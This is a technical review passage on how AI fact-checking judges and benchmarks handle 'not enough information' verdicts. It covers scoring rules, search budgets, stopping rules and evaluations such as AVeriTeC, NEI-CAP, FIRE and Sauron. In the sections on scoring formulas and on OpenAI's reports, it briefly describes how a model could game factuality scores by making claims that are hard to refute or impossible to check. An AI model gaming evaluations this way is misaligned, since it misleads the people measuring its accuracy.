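AVeriTeC's first baseline system also did far worse on NEI when it had to search. Schlichtkrull and colleagues scored each label with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if the system finds most of the claims with that label and seldom applies the label wrongly. The system scored 0.59 on NEI with the annotators' evidence but 0.16 with evidence from its own searches. On refuted claims it fell only from 0.74 to 0.69. Some of the drop on NEI may have occurred because the annotators entered "No answer could be found" for questions they couldn't answer, a giveaway that search results don't contain.

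### Undecided claims in the AVeriTeC competitions

Later systems did much better on AVeriTeC overall. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition with 21 entries, in which the winner scored 63% and the baseline 11%. Akhtar and colleagues ran a second competition in 2025 with seven teams and 1,000 new claims. Teams could use only models with downloadable weights, and their systems had to run on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim. The winner scored 33%, but this can't be compared with the earlier 63% because the claims, the restrictions and the method of scoring evidence had all changed.

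No system in the second competition scored above 0.1 on either NEI claims or claims with conflicting evidence. The averages were 0.03 for NEI and 0.02 for conflicting evidence, compared with 0.22 for supported claims and 0.28 for refuted ones. Four of the seven teams scored zero on both undecided labels. The test set had only 42 NEI claims and 17 with conflicting evidence, so the best NEI score, 0.10, amounts to about four claims.

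These scores may understate how well the systems recognise NEI. A system got credit for a claim only if its verdict was right and a language model judged that its evidence covered more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. A correct NEI verdict with different evidence got no credit.

The competition also gave teams little reason to work on these labels. The two undecided labels applied to only 5.9% of the claims, so a system that never used them lost at most 5.9 percentage points, and some teams did leave them out. The share is so small partly because fact-checkers tend to choose claims that they can show to be false or misleading. By contrast, 40% of the claims in Song and colleagues' sample of language models' answers were inconclusive. A developer who picked a judge by its AVeriTeC score could easily end up using one that almost never answers NEI on text where NEI is often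 the right answer.

Akhtar and colleagues obtained more direct evidence of the problem by having human raters read the evidence that the systems had retrieved, in about 200 cases, and choose a verdict themselves. Where a rater judged the evidence insufficient, the systems had still given a definite verdict about 70% of the time ("refuted" in 41% of cases and "supported" in 30%) and had answered NEI only 24% of the time. Where the rater thought the evidence supported the claim, the systems agreed 80% of the time. The sample is small, but the right answer here depended on the evidence the systems actually had.

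### Training on different kinds of NEI

Qiu and colleagues tested how much what a model learns depends on how its NEI examples were made. Their method, NEI-CAP, records how each example was made, so a developer can train on one kind and test on another. They worked mainly with SciFact, a set of expert-written scientific claims with research abstracts as evidence. The models were verifiers, which label a claim from the evidence they are given and don't search for more.

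The team made five versions of the data with comparable mixes of supported and refuted claims, changing only the evidence for the NEI claims. Each test set had 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI examples. The team trained a separate copy of DeBERTa, a small language model, on each version and tested every copy on all five test sets.

The hardest NEI examples used passages closely related to the claim, and such passages can settle the claim. Two annotators therefore checked 250 of these examples. They found that 223 of the passages were insufficient, 14 supported the claim, and 13 refuted it. They classed 195 of the 223 as hard, and 54 of those were in the held-out test set. The table gives each DeBERTa copy's answers for these 54 examples, all of which should be labeled NEI.

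| NEI evidence used in training | What the verifier read | Answered NEI (correct) | Answered "supported" | Answered "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | An empty field or a fixed "no evidence" marker | 0% | 87% | 13% |
| Position-biased | Uninformative sentences from predictable places in a document | 0% | 91% | 9% |
| Random | Text about something else | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Cited | Text from a paper cited for the claim, without the decisive passage | 68% | 7% | 25% |
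| Near-miss | Text that shares many of the claim's words but does not settle it | 69% | 14% | 17% |

The verifier trained on placeholders never predicted NEI on these cases, yet its F1 on NEI was 1.0 when the test also used placeholders. A developer who built the training and test sets the same way would have missed this failure. Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other small models, RoBERTa and SciBERT, training each of the three models five times. In all 15 runs, the F1 on NEI was 1.0 on placeholders and 0 on near-miss and cited evidence.

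### Why related text passes for support

In the placeholder version, every training example with real text was either supported or refuted. The verifier could therefore get all the NEI examples right by checking whether there was any real text, without learning to assess whether the text settled the claim. When it later received a related but insufficient passage, it could in effect choose only between "supported" and "refuted", and a passage that repeats the claim's terms without denying anything looks more like support.

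The preference for "supported" was weaker than the 87% suggests. On the 54 cases, the placeholder-trained DeBERTa gave NEI an average probability of 0.013, "supported" 0.54 and "refuted" 0.45. Qiu and colleagues call this high-confidence misclassification. The verifier did rule out NEI with high confidence, but it split the remaining probability almost evenly, and a slight lean towards support was enough to produce "supported" in most cases. SciBERT, trained the same way, answered "supported" 57% of the time and "refuted" 43%. A contradiction-only judge built on either verifier would pass most of these claims, each with a text that appeared to support it.

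The random version gives the best evidence that shared wording misleads a verifier. Its NEI passages were nearly as long as the ones the annotators had checked, averaging 182 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 217, but they shared far less wording with their claims. A verifier could therefore learn to answer NEI only when the text is on another subject. That rule fails on the 54 cases, which are all on or near the claim's subject, and the verifier answered "supported" for 57% of them.

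Length seems to have mattered too. Position-biased passages averaged only about 22 tokens, judging from the sizes of the test sets, so a verifier could recognise them by their shortness. Another set contained insufficient passages from the same documents as the decisive ones, averaging 24 tokens. The placeholder-trained DeBERTa, which had scored zero on the 54 longer passages, answered NEI for 90% of these, probably because it treated very short passages much like empty ones. RoBERTa answered NEI for 53% and SciBERT for none, so the models learned different shortcuts from the same training data.

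Each claim in the HoVer benchmark needs several facts, spread over several Wikipedia articles, so removing one fact creates another kind of related but insufficient evidence. One claim is that the rugby player Brett Herron's team competes in two named tournaments. With one of the necessary facts removed, a placeholder-trained verifier still gave "supported" a probability of 0.98. Across the HoVer test set, placeholder training again produced no NEI answers when a fact was missing. Training on evidence with a missing fact raised recall, the share of NEI cases identified, to 76%. These figures are less certain than those from SciFact because nobody had checked by hand that the remaining text was insufficient in each case.

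A search-based judge mostly reads text that resembles the claim, so near-miss and missing-fact examples are much closer to its usual input than placeholders or random sentences are.

### What mixed training repaired

Real benchmarks often contain several kinds of NEI evidence, so Qiu and colleagues also trained DeBERTa on mixtures. Training on placeholder, random and position-biased evidence left recall on the 54 cases at 18%. Training on near-miss and cited evidence raised it to 77%, and a balanced mixture of all five kinds raised it to 92%. Even after balanced training, F1 on NEI was about 0.90 on the three easier kinds and 0.80 on near-miss and cited evidence. An average over all five would therefore overstate the verifier's performance on near-miss and cited evidence, the kinds that matter most to a search-based judge.

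Qwen2.5-7B, a larger, general-purpose language model with about seven billion parameters, answered NEI for 96% of the 54 cases without any of this training. This was partly because it overused the label, giving it to 45% of all the examples in the main tests when the correct share was 34.5%. After further training on 831 examples with placeholder evidence for NEI, it recognised only 1% of the 54 cases. After the same amount of training on near-miss and cited evidence, it recognised 90%, and with the balanced mixture, 86%. The mixtures lowered recall slightly from the original 96% but raised the model's F1 on refuted claims from 0.53 to about 0.79.

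A model that always answers NEI would score 100% recall on the 54 cases, so recall alone can't show whether a model weighs the evidence. For a stricter test, the team paired each of 114 claims with a decisive passage and an insufficient one. To pass, a model had to answer "supported" or "refuted" correctly for the decisive passage and NEI for the other. Qwen passed on 54% of the pairs before further training, 13% after placeholder training and 65% after training on either mixture.

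In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed parts of evidence that had been sufficient and tested whether fact-checking models detected the omission.

The NEI-CAP results have limits. With 54 cases, a score of zero is compatible with a true recall of up to 6.6%, and the difference between 68% and 69% in the table is not meaningful. The team selected the cases for difficulty, so the error rates do not predict how often a working judge would go wrong. The annotators agreed well on whether a passage was insufficient, but when both chose NEI, they agreed on the type of insufficiency only 55% of the time. DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT are far smaller than the language models that now serve as judges, and Qwen's 96% suggests that a capable model doesn't start out with this weakness. The experiments show that training can introduce the weakness,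 and that a test built from the same kind of examples as the training data won't reveal it. Qiu and colleagues recommend that developers report separate scores for each kind of NEI evidence, and how often the model answers "supported" when the evidence is insufficient.

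## How an undecided verdict is turned into "true"

Even when a judge recognises that its evidence is inconclusive, the claim can still be recorded as true. Between the search results and the published score, the claim passes through an output format, the judge's instructions, a default for unfinished searches, a scoring formula and a report, any of which can have no option for "undecided". Designers have tried several safeguards, most of which require the judge to show its evidence before deciding, but these also lose some correct verdicts.

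### Formats, instructions and defaults

If a judge can answer only "yes" or "no", the wording of the question determines whether an undecided claim passes. When the question is "Does the evidence support this claim?", the answer for an undecided claim is "no", and the claim fails. When the question is "Does the evidence contradict this claim?", the answer is still "no", but the claim passes. The reward judge in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* is instructed to look only for contradictions.

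Asking a model whether evidence supports a claim is not enough if the model doesn't really answer the question. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, Kumar (2026) built a system that answers questions about a video and cites a timestamp for each claim. A vision model then looked at each claim with its cited frame and answered yes or no to whether the frame supported the claim. It approved all 40 claims in the test, including one that the car in the video is blue, although the video has no car.

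Kumar next had the vision model describe the frame without seeing the claim, then asked a language model whether the description supported the claim. The language model rejected all 40 claims under strict wording and none under wording that allowed paraphrase. Under the strict wording, it rejected one claim because the claim mentioned a squirrel where the description had "squirrel character". Both models were very small by current standards, so larger judges may well do better. But a bare "yes" doesn't show whether a judge found support for the claim or accepted it without finding any.

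Some searches end without an answer from the judge. FIRE makes its model answer when the query budget runs out, but a program also has to handle searches that time out and replies it can't read. In these cases, a contradiction-only judge can wrongly pass a claim even if nobody chose that default. If the program marks every claim as passed and changes the mark only when it finds a refutation, a claim stays marked as passed when its search crashes.

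Pavlíček and colleagues ran 16 versions of their fact-checker on 293 claims, and 262 of the 4,688 checks (5.6%) ended in a technical failure, often because the judge's reply was in the wrong format. They recorded these failures separately from NEI and counted them as errors. A program that starts each claim as unsupported would instead leave those claims marked unsupported, which is wrong for the true ones but never passes a false claim because a check failed.

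### Seven neutral labels and four contradictions

Kumar's final design used a small classifier trained for natural language inference, which decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Here these labels correspond to support, refutation and NEI. The system passed a claim only if the description of the cited frame, or of a neighbouring frame, entailed it.

The test video was *Big Buck Bunny*, a ten-minute animated film. Five of the 12 questions rested on a false premise, such as one that asked what the dragon does, when the film has no dragon. The system caught 11 of the 14 claims in the answers to those five questions. Kumar checked the other three by hand and found that they were true and avoided the premise. The classifier labelled 7 of the 11 fabricated claims neutral and 4 contradicted.

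A contradiction-only rule applied to the same labels would have caught those 4, or 36%, and passed the other 7. It would have missed them because a description of a squirrel on a branch doesn't mention that there is no car, just as web pages about Shakira seldom mention that she isn't Canadian.

When support was required, the system still passed all 19 claims about what really happens in the film, but this was an easy test. The system had written those claims from the vision model's earlier descriptions of the same frames, and the model probably described them in nearly the same way during the check. If it had misread a frame both times, the misreading would have passed.

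The sample has only 11 fabricated claims, from answers to five questions about one cartoon. A 95% confidence interval for the share that a contradiction-only rule would catch runs from about 11% to 69%, and even this is too narrow because it treats claims from the same answer as independent. As Kumar describes the procedure, a failed claim keeps the result from the last frame checked, so an earlier frame may have contradicted a claim recorded as neutral. The paper's tables also give different figures for the share of the 40 claims that the final system flagged, 68% in one and 30% in another, and only the 30% fits the label counts. The study is more useful for showing how the rule misses fabricated claims than for estimating how many it misses.

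### Three scores for one answer

Suppose a model's answer contains ten claims, and the judge finds four supported, one contradicted and five undecided. The answer's score depends heavily on how the scoring formula counts the five undecided claims.

| Undecided claims count as | Calculation | Score | Score if the answer had five more undecided claims | Share of undecided claims that must be true for the score to be right |
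|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (4 + 5) / 10 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Nothing (left out) | 4 / (4 + 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% |
| False | 4 / 10 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0% |

If a share p of the undecided claims is true, the answer's real accuracy is (4 + 5p)/10, so each scoring rule amounts to a guess about p. Even leaving the undecided claims out assumes that they are true at the same rate as the claims the search settled. There is no good reason to expect this, because a search settles claims about well-documented subjects more often than claims about obscure ones.

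Under the simple search model, with its illustrative rates and even prior odds, a claim has a 0.33 probability of being true after an empty search on a well-documented subject and 0.48 on an obscure one. The expected accuracy of the example answer is then 0.57 or 0.64, respectively, and none of the three rules gives a value close to either.

The rules also give writers different incentives. When undecided claims count as true, a writer can raise the score by adding statements that nobody can check. When they are left out of the score, adding them has no effect, so an answer with one supported claim and nine undecided ones scores 1.0. When they count as false, a writer lowers the score by including a true but obscure fact, such as Ruth Ellery's year as deputy clerk.

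In Song and colleagues' sample of 320 claims, switching between the two kinds of judge moved the share passed from 55% to 95%. Leaving out the undecided claims would give 92%, much closer to the 95% from counting them as true than to the 55% from counting them as false, because the search results contradicted so few claims. The same happens on a larger scale in LLMpedia's *Factuality Evaluation*, an audit of claims from a large run of GPT-5-mini. It lists 17,224 supported verdicts, 254 refuted and 15,390 unverifiable. The score is 99.2% if unverifiable verdicts count as true, 98.5% if they are left out and 52.4% if they count as false.

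These are shares of verdicts rather than claims. The audit covered 20,092 claims and pooled verdicts from Wikipedia and the wider web, so a claim that was unverifiable on Wikipedia may have had support elsewhere. The low figure therefore makes claims with no support in either source seem more common than they were.

Another option is to estimate p. Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes, now also ranks them on factuality and has labelled more than two million claims to do so. Its system skips statements that nobody could check on the web, such as opinions and details of invented stories. Search agents estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified annotations, then averages them over the answer. If the agents gave each undecided claim in the example a probability of 0.5 and were certain about the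 rest, the answer would score 0.65.

This approach is better than a fixed rule if the probabilities are right for undecided claims in particular. A set of verified annotations probably contains few claims that annotators couldn't settle, and those are the claims for which the estimate matters most. Arena's filter doesn't solve this problem, because it excludes claims based on their kind, not on whether a search found anything. "Ansel Corvane won the Halvern Medal" is the kind of claim people can normally check.

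### Reports with no undecided category

A published figure can drop the undecided label even if the judge recorded it. OpenAI let one of its graders for GPT-5 answer "unsure", but its main chart for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, has no such category. For the reasoning version of GPT-5, the chart gives 4.5% incorrect claims and 7.2 correct claims per answer. If every claim was either correct or incorrect, an average answer contained about 7.5 claims. If some claims were undecided and left out of both groups, it contained more. The chart doesn't give the total number of claims, so readers can't tell which is the case.

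The more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) also has no rule, in its section on hallucinations, for claims that the grader can neither confirm nor refute. OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and measured how often its answers contained any error and how often they repeated the reported one. It found substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

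The missing rule matters more for the count of all errors than for the count of repeated errors, because for repeated errors the grader starts with a specific mistake to look for. If the count of all errors includes only those the grader can establish, a model could improve its score by replacing false claims that are easy to refute with ones that are hard to refute. Publishing the numbers of supported, refuted and undecided claims, as LLMpedia does, would let readers apply whichever scoring rule they think fits.

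### A falsifier that has to find support

A judge that searches mainly for refutations need not pass everything it fails to refute. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for questions whose answer must satisfy many conditions. One AI agent, the Searcher, gathers evidence and proposes candidate answers. From time to time, the system hands each candidate to a separate agent, the Falsifier, which tries to refute it.

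The Falsifier searches for evidence against a candidate answer before searching for evidence that supports it, then returns "reject", "survive" or "uncertain". Its instructions allow "survive" only when it finds direct support for the key conditions, not merely when it finds no contradiction. If the searches failed, it must return "uncertain". The Searcher may not give an answer that the Falsifier rejected or marked uncertain unless later evidence resolves the problem.

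In one example, the task was to identify an Indian sportsperson born before the country's independence who had won gold at an event in a capital city. The Searcher proposed Joseph G Abraham, who matched the clues about an award and a gold medal. The Falsifier found that he was born after independence and had won his medal in Guangzhou, which is not a capital. The Searcher dropped him and eventually reached the right answer, Tulsidas Balaram.

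Dou and colleagues cite Popper as their inspiration, but a candidate that was merely "corroborated" in his sense would be "uncertain" here.

Adding the Falsifier to an untrained four-billion-parameter model raised its average score on five search benchmarks from 51.8 to 55.5. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, which tests the collection of many facts, and the score on another, GAIA, fell from 65.0 to 62.1. After Dou and colleagues trained the model to work with the Falsifier, the average reached 64.7. Removing the Falsifier from the full system lowered the average to 52.8, a larger drop than removing any other part they tested.

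So the Falsifier as a whole seems to help a good deal. Dou and colleagues never ran a version in which an unrefuted candidate could survive, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the rule about "survive". The results also don't show how often a false candidate survived despite the rule, because the benchmarks score the final answers and not the Falsifier's verdicts.

### Failing what the search left open

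In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) describe a judge, Sauron, that decides against a claim by default when its search is inconclusive. Sauron grades the work of AI agents against a list of criteria, such as whether a saved spending report matches the account data. It searches the agent's activity log and the files the agent left behind instead of the web, but these searches can also be inconclusive.

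In Sauron, an investigating model proposes findings and gives the location of the source for each. A separate check compares each finding with its source and rejects those the source doesn't support. Sauron accepts a verdict of "met" or "unmet" only if verified findings support it. When the budget runs out, the investigator gets one last turn to decide from the findings it already has. Sauron then marks any criterion still undecided as "unmet" and records that evidence was missing.

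Sauron also distinguishes exploratory searches from exhaustive ones. Finding no match in an exploratory search doesn't count as proof of absence, but a check through every recorded tool call can prove that the agent never used a particular tool, because the log is meant to contain every call. Likewise, a criterion that negative numbers must appear in parentheses counts as met if a scan of the whole spreadsheet finds no negative numbers. In these two cases, the refutation rate is close to 1 and the closed-world assumption is reasonable, so failing to find a violation verifies the claim.

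On 2,586 human-graded criteria, Sauron identified unmet criteria with an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best of four other judges. In 637 pairs of records, each with one clean record and one containing a planted fault, it flagged 97% of the faulty records and 2% of the clean ones. The separate check on findings added little for its cost, since removing it lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%.

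Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 cases in which Sauron disagreed with the human graders on those 2,586 criteria. In 48 of them, Sauron interpreted the criterion more strictly than the graders did, often failing the agent over one subclause or the literal wording. Only three of the 65 were about what the evidence showed. This is a good result for the evidence rules and suggests that a strict judge's mistakes will come mostly from how it interprets the claim.

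Defaulting to "unmet" is cautious when a criterion describes good work, but some criteria describe violations, such as sending a message that nobody asked for. If Sauron runs out of budget on one of those, "unmet" means that the agent did not commit the violation, even though the search was unfinished. Anyone who reads the full output can tell from the marker that the verdict was undecided, but a total computed from the verdicts alone loses that information. There were so few disagreements over evidence that this can't have happened often in the test. A designer copying the default should still set it separately for each criterion, so that the agent never gets credit for something the judge didn't establish.

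### A passage behind every definite verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues put their guard after the judge. The judge gives a verdict and also rates each passage it read as supporting or refuting the claim. A program then checks that the parts of the reply agree, and replaces the verdict with NEI if they don't. Four rules apply:

- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge rated the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
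- A verdict of "supported" needs the judge to report that the evidence covers everything in the claim.
- The judge must answer "conflicting evidence" if it rated passages in opposite directions, and only then.
- If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

The main test used one nine-billion-parameter model on claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. In a setting where the judge almost always received the right passages, these rules produced 18 of the 33 mistaken NEI verdicts described earlier, all given when the judge had the complete evidence. The rules cut correct verdicts on the 100 AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65 but made almost no difference on FEVER and FEVER 2.0.

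The check on reported statements caused most of the damage. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. The program applied it to the claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because it mistook "states" for a verb of speaking. The rule on conflicting evidence did no harm, since all five verdicts it replaced were wrong. The AVeriTeC loss therefore came mainly from applying the reported-statement check to the wrong claims, not from requiring a passage to support each verdict.

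The judge itself chose NEI for the other 15 of those 33 claims. For example, it did not treat a passage calling a film science fiction as refuting the claim that it was a horror film, and it did not calculate a percentage from two numbers it had read. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, and the judge answered that this did not settle whether the event had happened. Pavlíček and colleagues used the AI model Claude to sort these cases, and they present the categories as exploratory, but the examples suggest that the judge required stronger proof than the annotators did.

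The rules' effect on accuracy also depends on the judge. When ten models read identical passages, without the check on reported statements, the rules replaced 57 correct verdicts with NEI and corrected 22 wrong ones. The net effect varied by model, from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of fifteen. In 27 cases, the judge's verdict was the opposite of its own ratings of the passages, and following the ratings would have given the right answer in 19. Returning NEI in such cases is safe, but it discards most of what the judge found.

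The harm from a mistaken NEI depends on how the judge treats it. The system labelled 30 AVeriTeC claims NEI, and the benchmark lists 19 of those as refuted. A support-required judge would fail all 19, so the mistake would do no harm there, but a contradiction-only judge would pass them all, even though the system had the evidence against nearly all of them. A guard that turns doubtful refutations into NEI therefore makes a contradiction-only judge worse.

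### Whether more searching settles the claim

An obvious remedy for undecided verdicts is to search until fewer claims are undecided. Pavlíček and colleagues compared five ways of controlling the search, using the same model as the judge in each. The simplest searches once, with the claim as the query. The "gate" has the model check whether the passages suffice and searches again if they don't. The "ledger" generates up to three questions and searches for each. The dependency controller puts the answer to one question into the next query, so it can look up who founded Acme and then search for the founder's birthplace. The tool agent chooses when to search, what to read and when to stop.

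They tested these on small collections built from the annotators' evidence, where a search is very unlikely to miss relevant evidence. They also tested all but the dependency controller on the full collections, which contain about 21 million Wikipedia passages and the archived web pages for each AVeriTeC claim. The three accuracy figures in each cell are for FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC.

| Search method | Accuracy, small collections (%) | Accuracy, full collections (%) | Model calls per claim, full collections |
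|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81 / 74 / 65 | 62 / 57 / 36 | About 1 |
| Gate | 81 / 69 / 65 | 65 / 56 / 34 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Ledger | 81 / 70 / 64 | 63 / 57 / 37 | 4.6 |
| Dependency controller | 67 / 52 / 45 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tool agent | 80 / 67 / 65 | 66 / 52 / 42 | 7.7–10.9 |

As expected, the extra searches brought no improvement on the small collections, where they had nothing left to find. On the full collections there was more to find, but no method recovered more than a small part of the lost accuracy. The tool agent's six-point lead on AVeriTeC is within the margin of error. Repeating the single search changed 32 of the 293 verdicts, even though the judge received an identical request for 292 of the claims, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a real difference.

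The Wikipedia results also show a limit of the guard. The single search correctly answered NEI for 49 of the 65 claims with that label when it used the small collections, but for only 14 when it used the whole of Wikipedia. Nearly all the new errors were definite verdicts. The small collections contained nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 claims, which made NEI an easy answer. Wikipedia supplied related pages, and the judge treated some of them as decisive, much as the verifiers in the NEI-CAP experiments did with near-miss passages. The rule requiring a passage behind each verdict didn't prevent this, because the judge itself rates the passage. Some of these verdicts may be right and the NEI labels wrong, since FEVER's annotators searched only briefly. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check for this.

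In a repeat of the comparison on 714 new Wikipedia claims, the single search got 55.7% right and the tool agent, which made nearly nine model calls per claim, got 54.2%. The agent was right more often on NEI claims (90 of 238, against 67) and less often on the rest. Of the 488 claims that had any evidence, the agent gave the judge all of it for 233, and the single search did so for 309. The agent's better record on NEI claims may therefore be due more to the judge seeing less evidence than to careful judgement.

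## Query budgets and stopping rules

A contradiction-only judge needs a rule for when to stop searching. The simplest rule is to fail a claim at the first refutation and pass it if the query budget runs out without one. A designer can make such a judge look more thorough by raising the budget, since every claim it passes has then survived more searches. The value of the extra searches depends on whether there was a refutation to find and whether the later queries reached pages the earlier ones missed.

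### The ceiling on repeated searches

Suppose that a share u of false claims has no refutation anywhere the judge can search. Each of the other false claims has one, and every query finds it with probability q, whatever the earlier queries returned. All n queries miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, so the refutation rate after n queries is:

d = (1 − u)(1 − (1 − q)^n)

The table uses the illustrative values u = 0.6 and q = 0.3. The third column starts from even odds and does not yet account for whether the search found support.

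| Queries | False claims refuted | Probability that an unrefuted claim is true | Chance that one more query refutes a surviving false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.532 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.576 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.600 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.621 | 0.6% |
| No limit | 40% | 0.625 | 0% |

This judge passes at least 60% of the false claims however large the budget, so it can catch at most 40%. A better search engine raises q, which lets the judge reach that ceiling with fewer queries. Only a lower u raises the ceiling, and u is high for obscure and fabricated claims because few people write anything that could conflict with them.

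Extra searches also make the judge reject more true claims. Suppose each query has a 1% chance of producing a mistaken refutation, whether the claim is true or false. The judge then rejects 10% of true claims after ten queries and 18% after twenty. Going from ten queries to twenty makes it reject about 9 more of every 100 true claims but only 6 more of every 100 false ones, and most of those 6 are rejected because of mistaken refutations. Genuine refutations level off at 40% while mistaken ones keep accumulating, so a judge that stops at the first apparent refutation would eventually reject almost every claim.

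### Near-duplicate queries

In the formula, every query has a fresh chance of finding the refutation, but language models tend to repeat themselves. When Xie and colleagues built FIRE, their model kept sending nearly identical queries even after they told it to look for new information. Prompting it for more varied queries didn't improve the results. Ending the search after two similar queries or results in a row cut search costs by a third and left accuracy almost unchanged, so the repeated queries had probably found very little.

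Suppose each query after the first has an 80% chance of returning only pages the judge has already read. With u and q as before, the judge refutes 24% of the false claims with ten such queries, fewer than it would with three independent queries.

Rewording a query may not help either if the refutation is hard to find, for example because it spells a name unusually. Suppose each query finds half of the existing refutations with probability 0.6 and can never find the other half. The average for a single query is still 0.3, but the ceiling falls from 40% to 20%. A designer who measures q on single queries and puts it into the formula will overestimate how much a larger query budget helps.

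Searching in another language is one way to reach different pages. The fact-checker in *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) can do this. Its foreign-language queries were on average 91–93% similar in meaning to its other queries, but the text they returned was less similar, at 83–87%. Making the system use other languages whenever it started a new round of searching raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%.

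In one example, the system checked a claim that Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people by 30 October 2020. Its English searches found a count of 219,660 from two days earlier, and it called the claim false. A Spanish query then found a CNN report of at least 226,711 deaths, and the system changed its verdict to true. It also wrote in its reasoning that 222,625 was above 225,000, so the correct verdict was based partly on an arithmetic mistake.

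### A test that can end undecided

In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), Abraham Wald described a more principled way to decide when to stop. His test compares two hypotheses after each observation and stops only when the evidence favours one of them strongly enough. A judge could use it by keeping a running likelihood ratio, for the claim being true versus false, across all its search results. To hold the rates of wrongly passing and wrongly failing claims to about 5% each, it would pass a claim when the ratio reached 19, fail it when the ratio fell to 1/19, and otherwise search again.

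With u = 0.6, finding no refutation cannot raise the ratio above 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The ratio is lower if a true claim would sometimes have produced support. Wald's test would therefore never pass the claim just because no refutation was found, whereas the contradiction-only rule passes it on the same evidence as soon as the budget runs out. A practical judge needs a budget, but a designer who adds one to Wald's test also needs a verdict, most naturally NEI, for claims whose ratio is still between the limits when the budget runs out.

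Some claims can pass this test without any support. For the earlier claim that nobody died on a particular flight, suppose only 2% of such deaths go unreported, each query finds an existing report with probability 0.7, and no page ever confirms an uneventful flight. After three searches find no report of a death, the ratio is 21.5 and the claim passes. Three searches could also find nothing about an obscure claim, so the test is only as reliable as the designer's estimates of u and q for each kind of claim.

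Some recent search agents also stop at a threshold. *LENS* (2026) describes an agent that searches long documents until it has strong enough evidence for even the least certain fact it needs, or until its budget runs out. Requiring evidence for every fact matters because finding one of them is often easy. *HALT* (2026) compares a rule that stops when the retrieved text covers every claim an answer depends on with a looser rule that stops at the first match. On two benchmarks where most questions need two facts, the looser rule stopped after the first search on 73% and 77% of the questions.

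Allowing an undecided verdict creates a different risk, that the judge will return it after too little searching. The instructions in *FineVerify* (2026) let a verifier answer "not found" but forbid that answer after only a superficial search. Wang and colleagues tell their judge to look for evidence on both sides and stop once it has enough to justify a decision. That decision can be that the evidence doesn't resolve the claim.

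### Fixed and flexible budgets

Earlier systems often fixed the number of searches in advance. SAFE, a fact-checker from 2024, ran five Google queries per fact by default, then decided whether the results supported the fact. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that SAFE cost $0.49 and took nearly 29 minutes per answer, and that it retrieved many duplicate search results.

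Their own method checks a Wikipedia page first and runs one Google query only if that page doesn't support the fact. On 786 facts from biographies, it agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for SAFE, at about a seventh of the cost. This doesn't show that one query is better than five, since the methods also differ in their use of Wikipedia, but SAFE's four additional queries did not make up for whatever the Wikipedia page contributed.

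FIRE lets its model decide when to stop searching, but the verdict must be "true" or "false" even if the search was inconclusive. On 559 claims, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, SAFE cost $0.43 for the model and $2.93 for searches, while FIRE cost $0.14 and $0.20. At about a tenth of a cent per search, SAFE ran five searches per claim and FIRE ran about one for every three claims. With the larger GPT-4o, FIRE ran about one search per claim.

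Most of FIRE's verdicts with GPT-4o-mini therefore came from the model's memory. Xie and colleagues tried requiring at least one or two searches per claim, which roughly doubled the search cost without improving accuracy. They concluded that most of the claims were too simple to need much searching. Tests of FIRE without its search tool support this. With GPT-4o, that version did about as well as the full system on two of three test sets. On the third, which seems to contain rarer facts, removing search lowered F1 on false claims from 0.68 to 0.57. These results are little help in setting budgets for obscure claims, which a model can't check from memory.

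PASS-FC stops after one round of searching if the verdict is "supported", and runs a second and final round if it is "contradicted" or "inconclusive". The Covid claim got its second search only because the first verdict went against it. The second round helps true claims, but it also gives false ones another chance to pass. If a false claim has an independent 10% chance of looking supported in each round, it has a 19% chance of passing over two rounds. The rule that stops at the first refutation has the opposite problem, since it never rechecks a mistaken refutation.

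| System | Search budget per claim | When it can stop early | Verdict if the search is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Five queries | Never | Not supported |
| Zhao and colleagues | One Wikipedia page, then one Google query | When Wikipedia supports the claim | Factual error |
| FIRE | A fixed cap | When the model is confident | True or false |
| PASS-FC | Two rounds of queries | After "supported" | Inconclusive |
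| OpenFC | 30 searches and page visits | When the evidence is sufficient | NEI |

### Scoring well by passing everything

Xie and colleagues also scored a baseline that labels every claim true without searching. A contradiction-only judge whose searches never find a refutation would give the same verdicts. The table compares this baseline with FIRE running on GPT-4o.

| Test set | F1 on true claims, "always true" | F1 on true claims, FIRE | F1 on false claims, "always true" | F1 on false claims, FIRE |
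|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.68 |
| FELM-WK | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.63 |
| BingCheck | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.68 |

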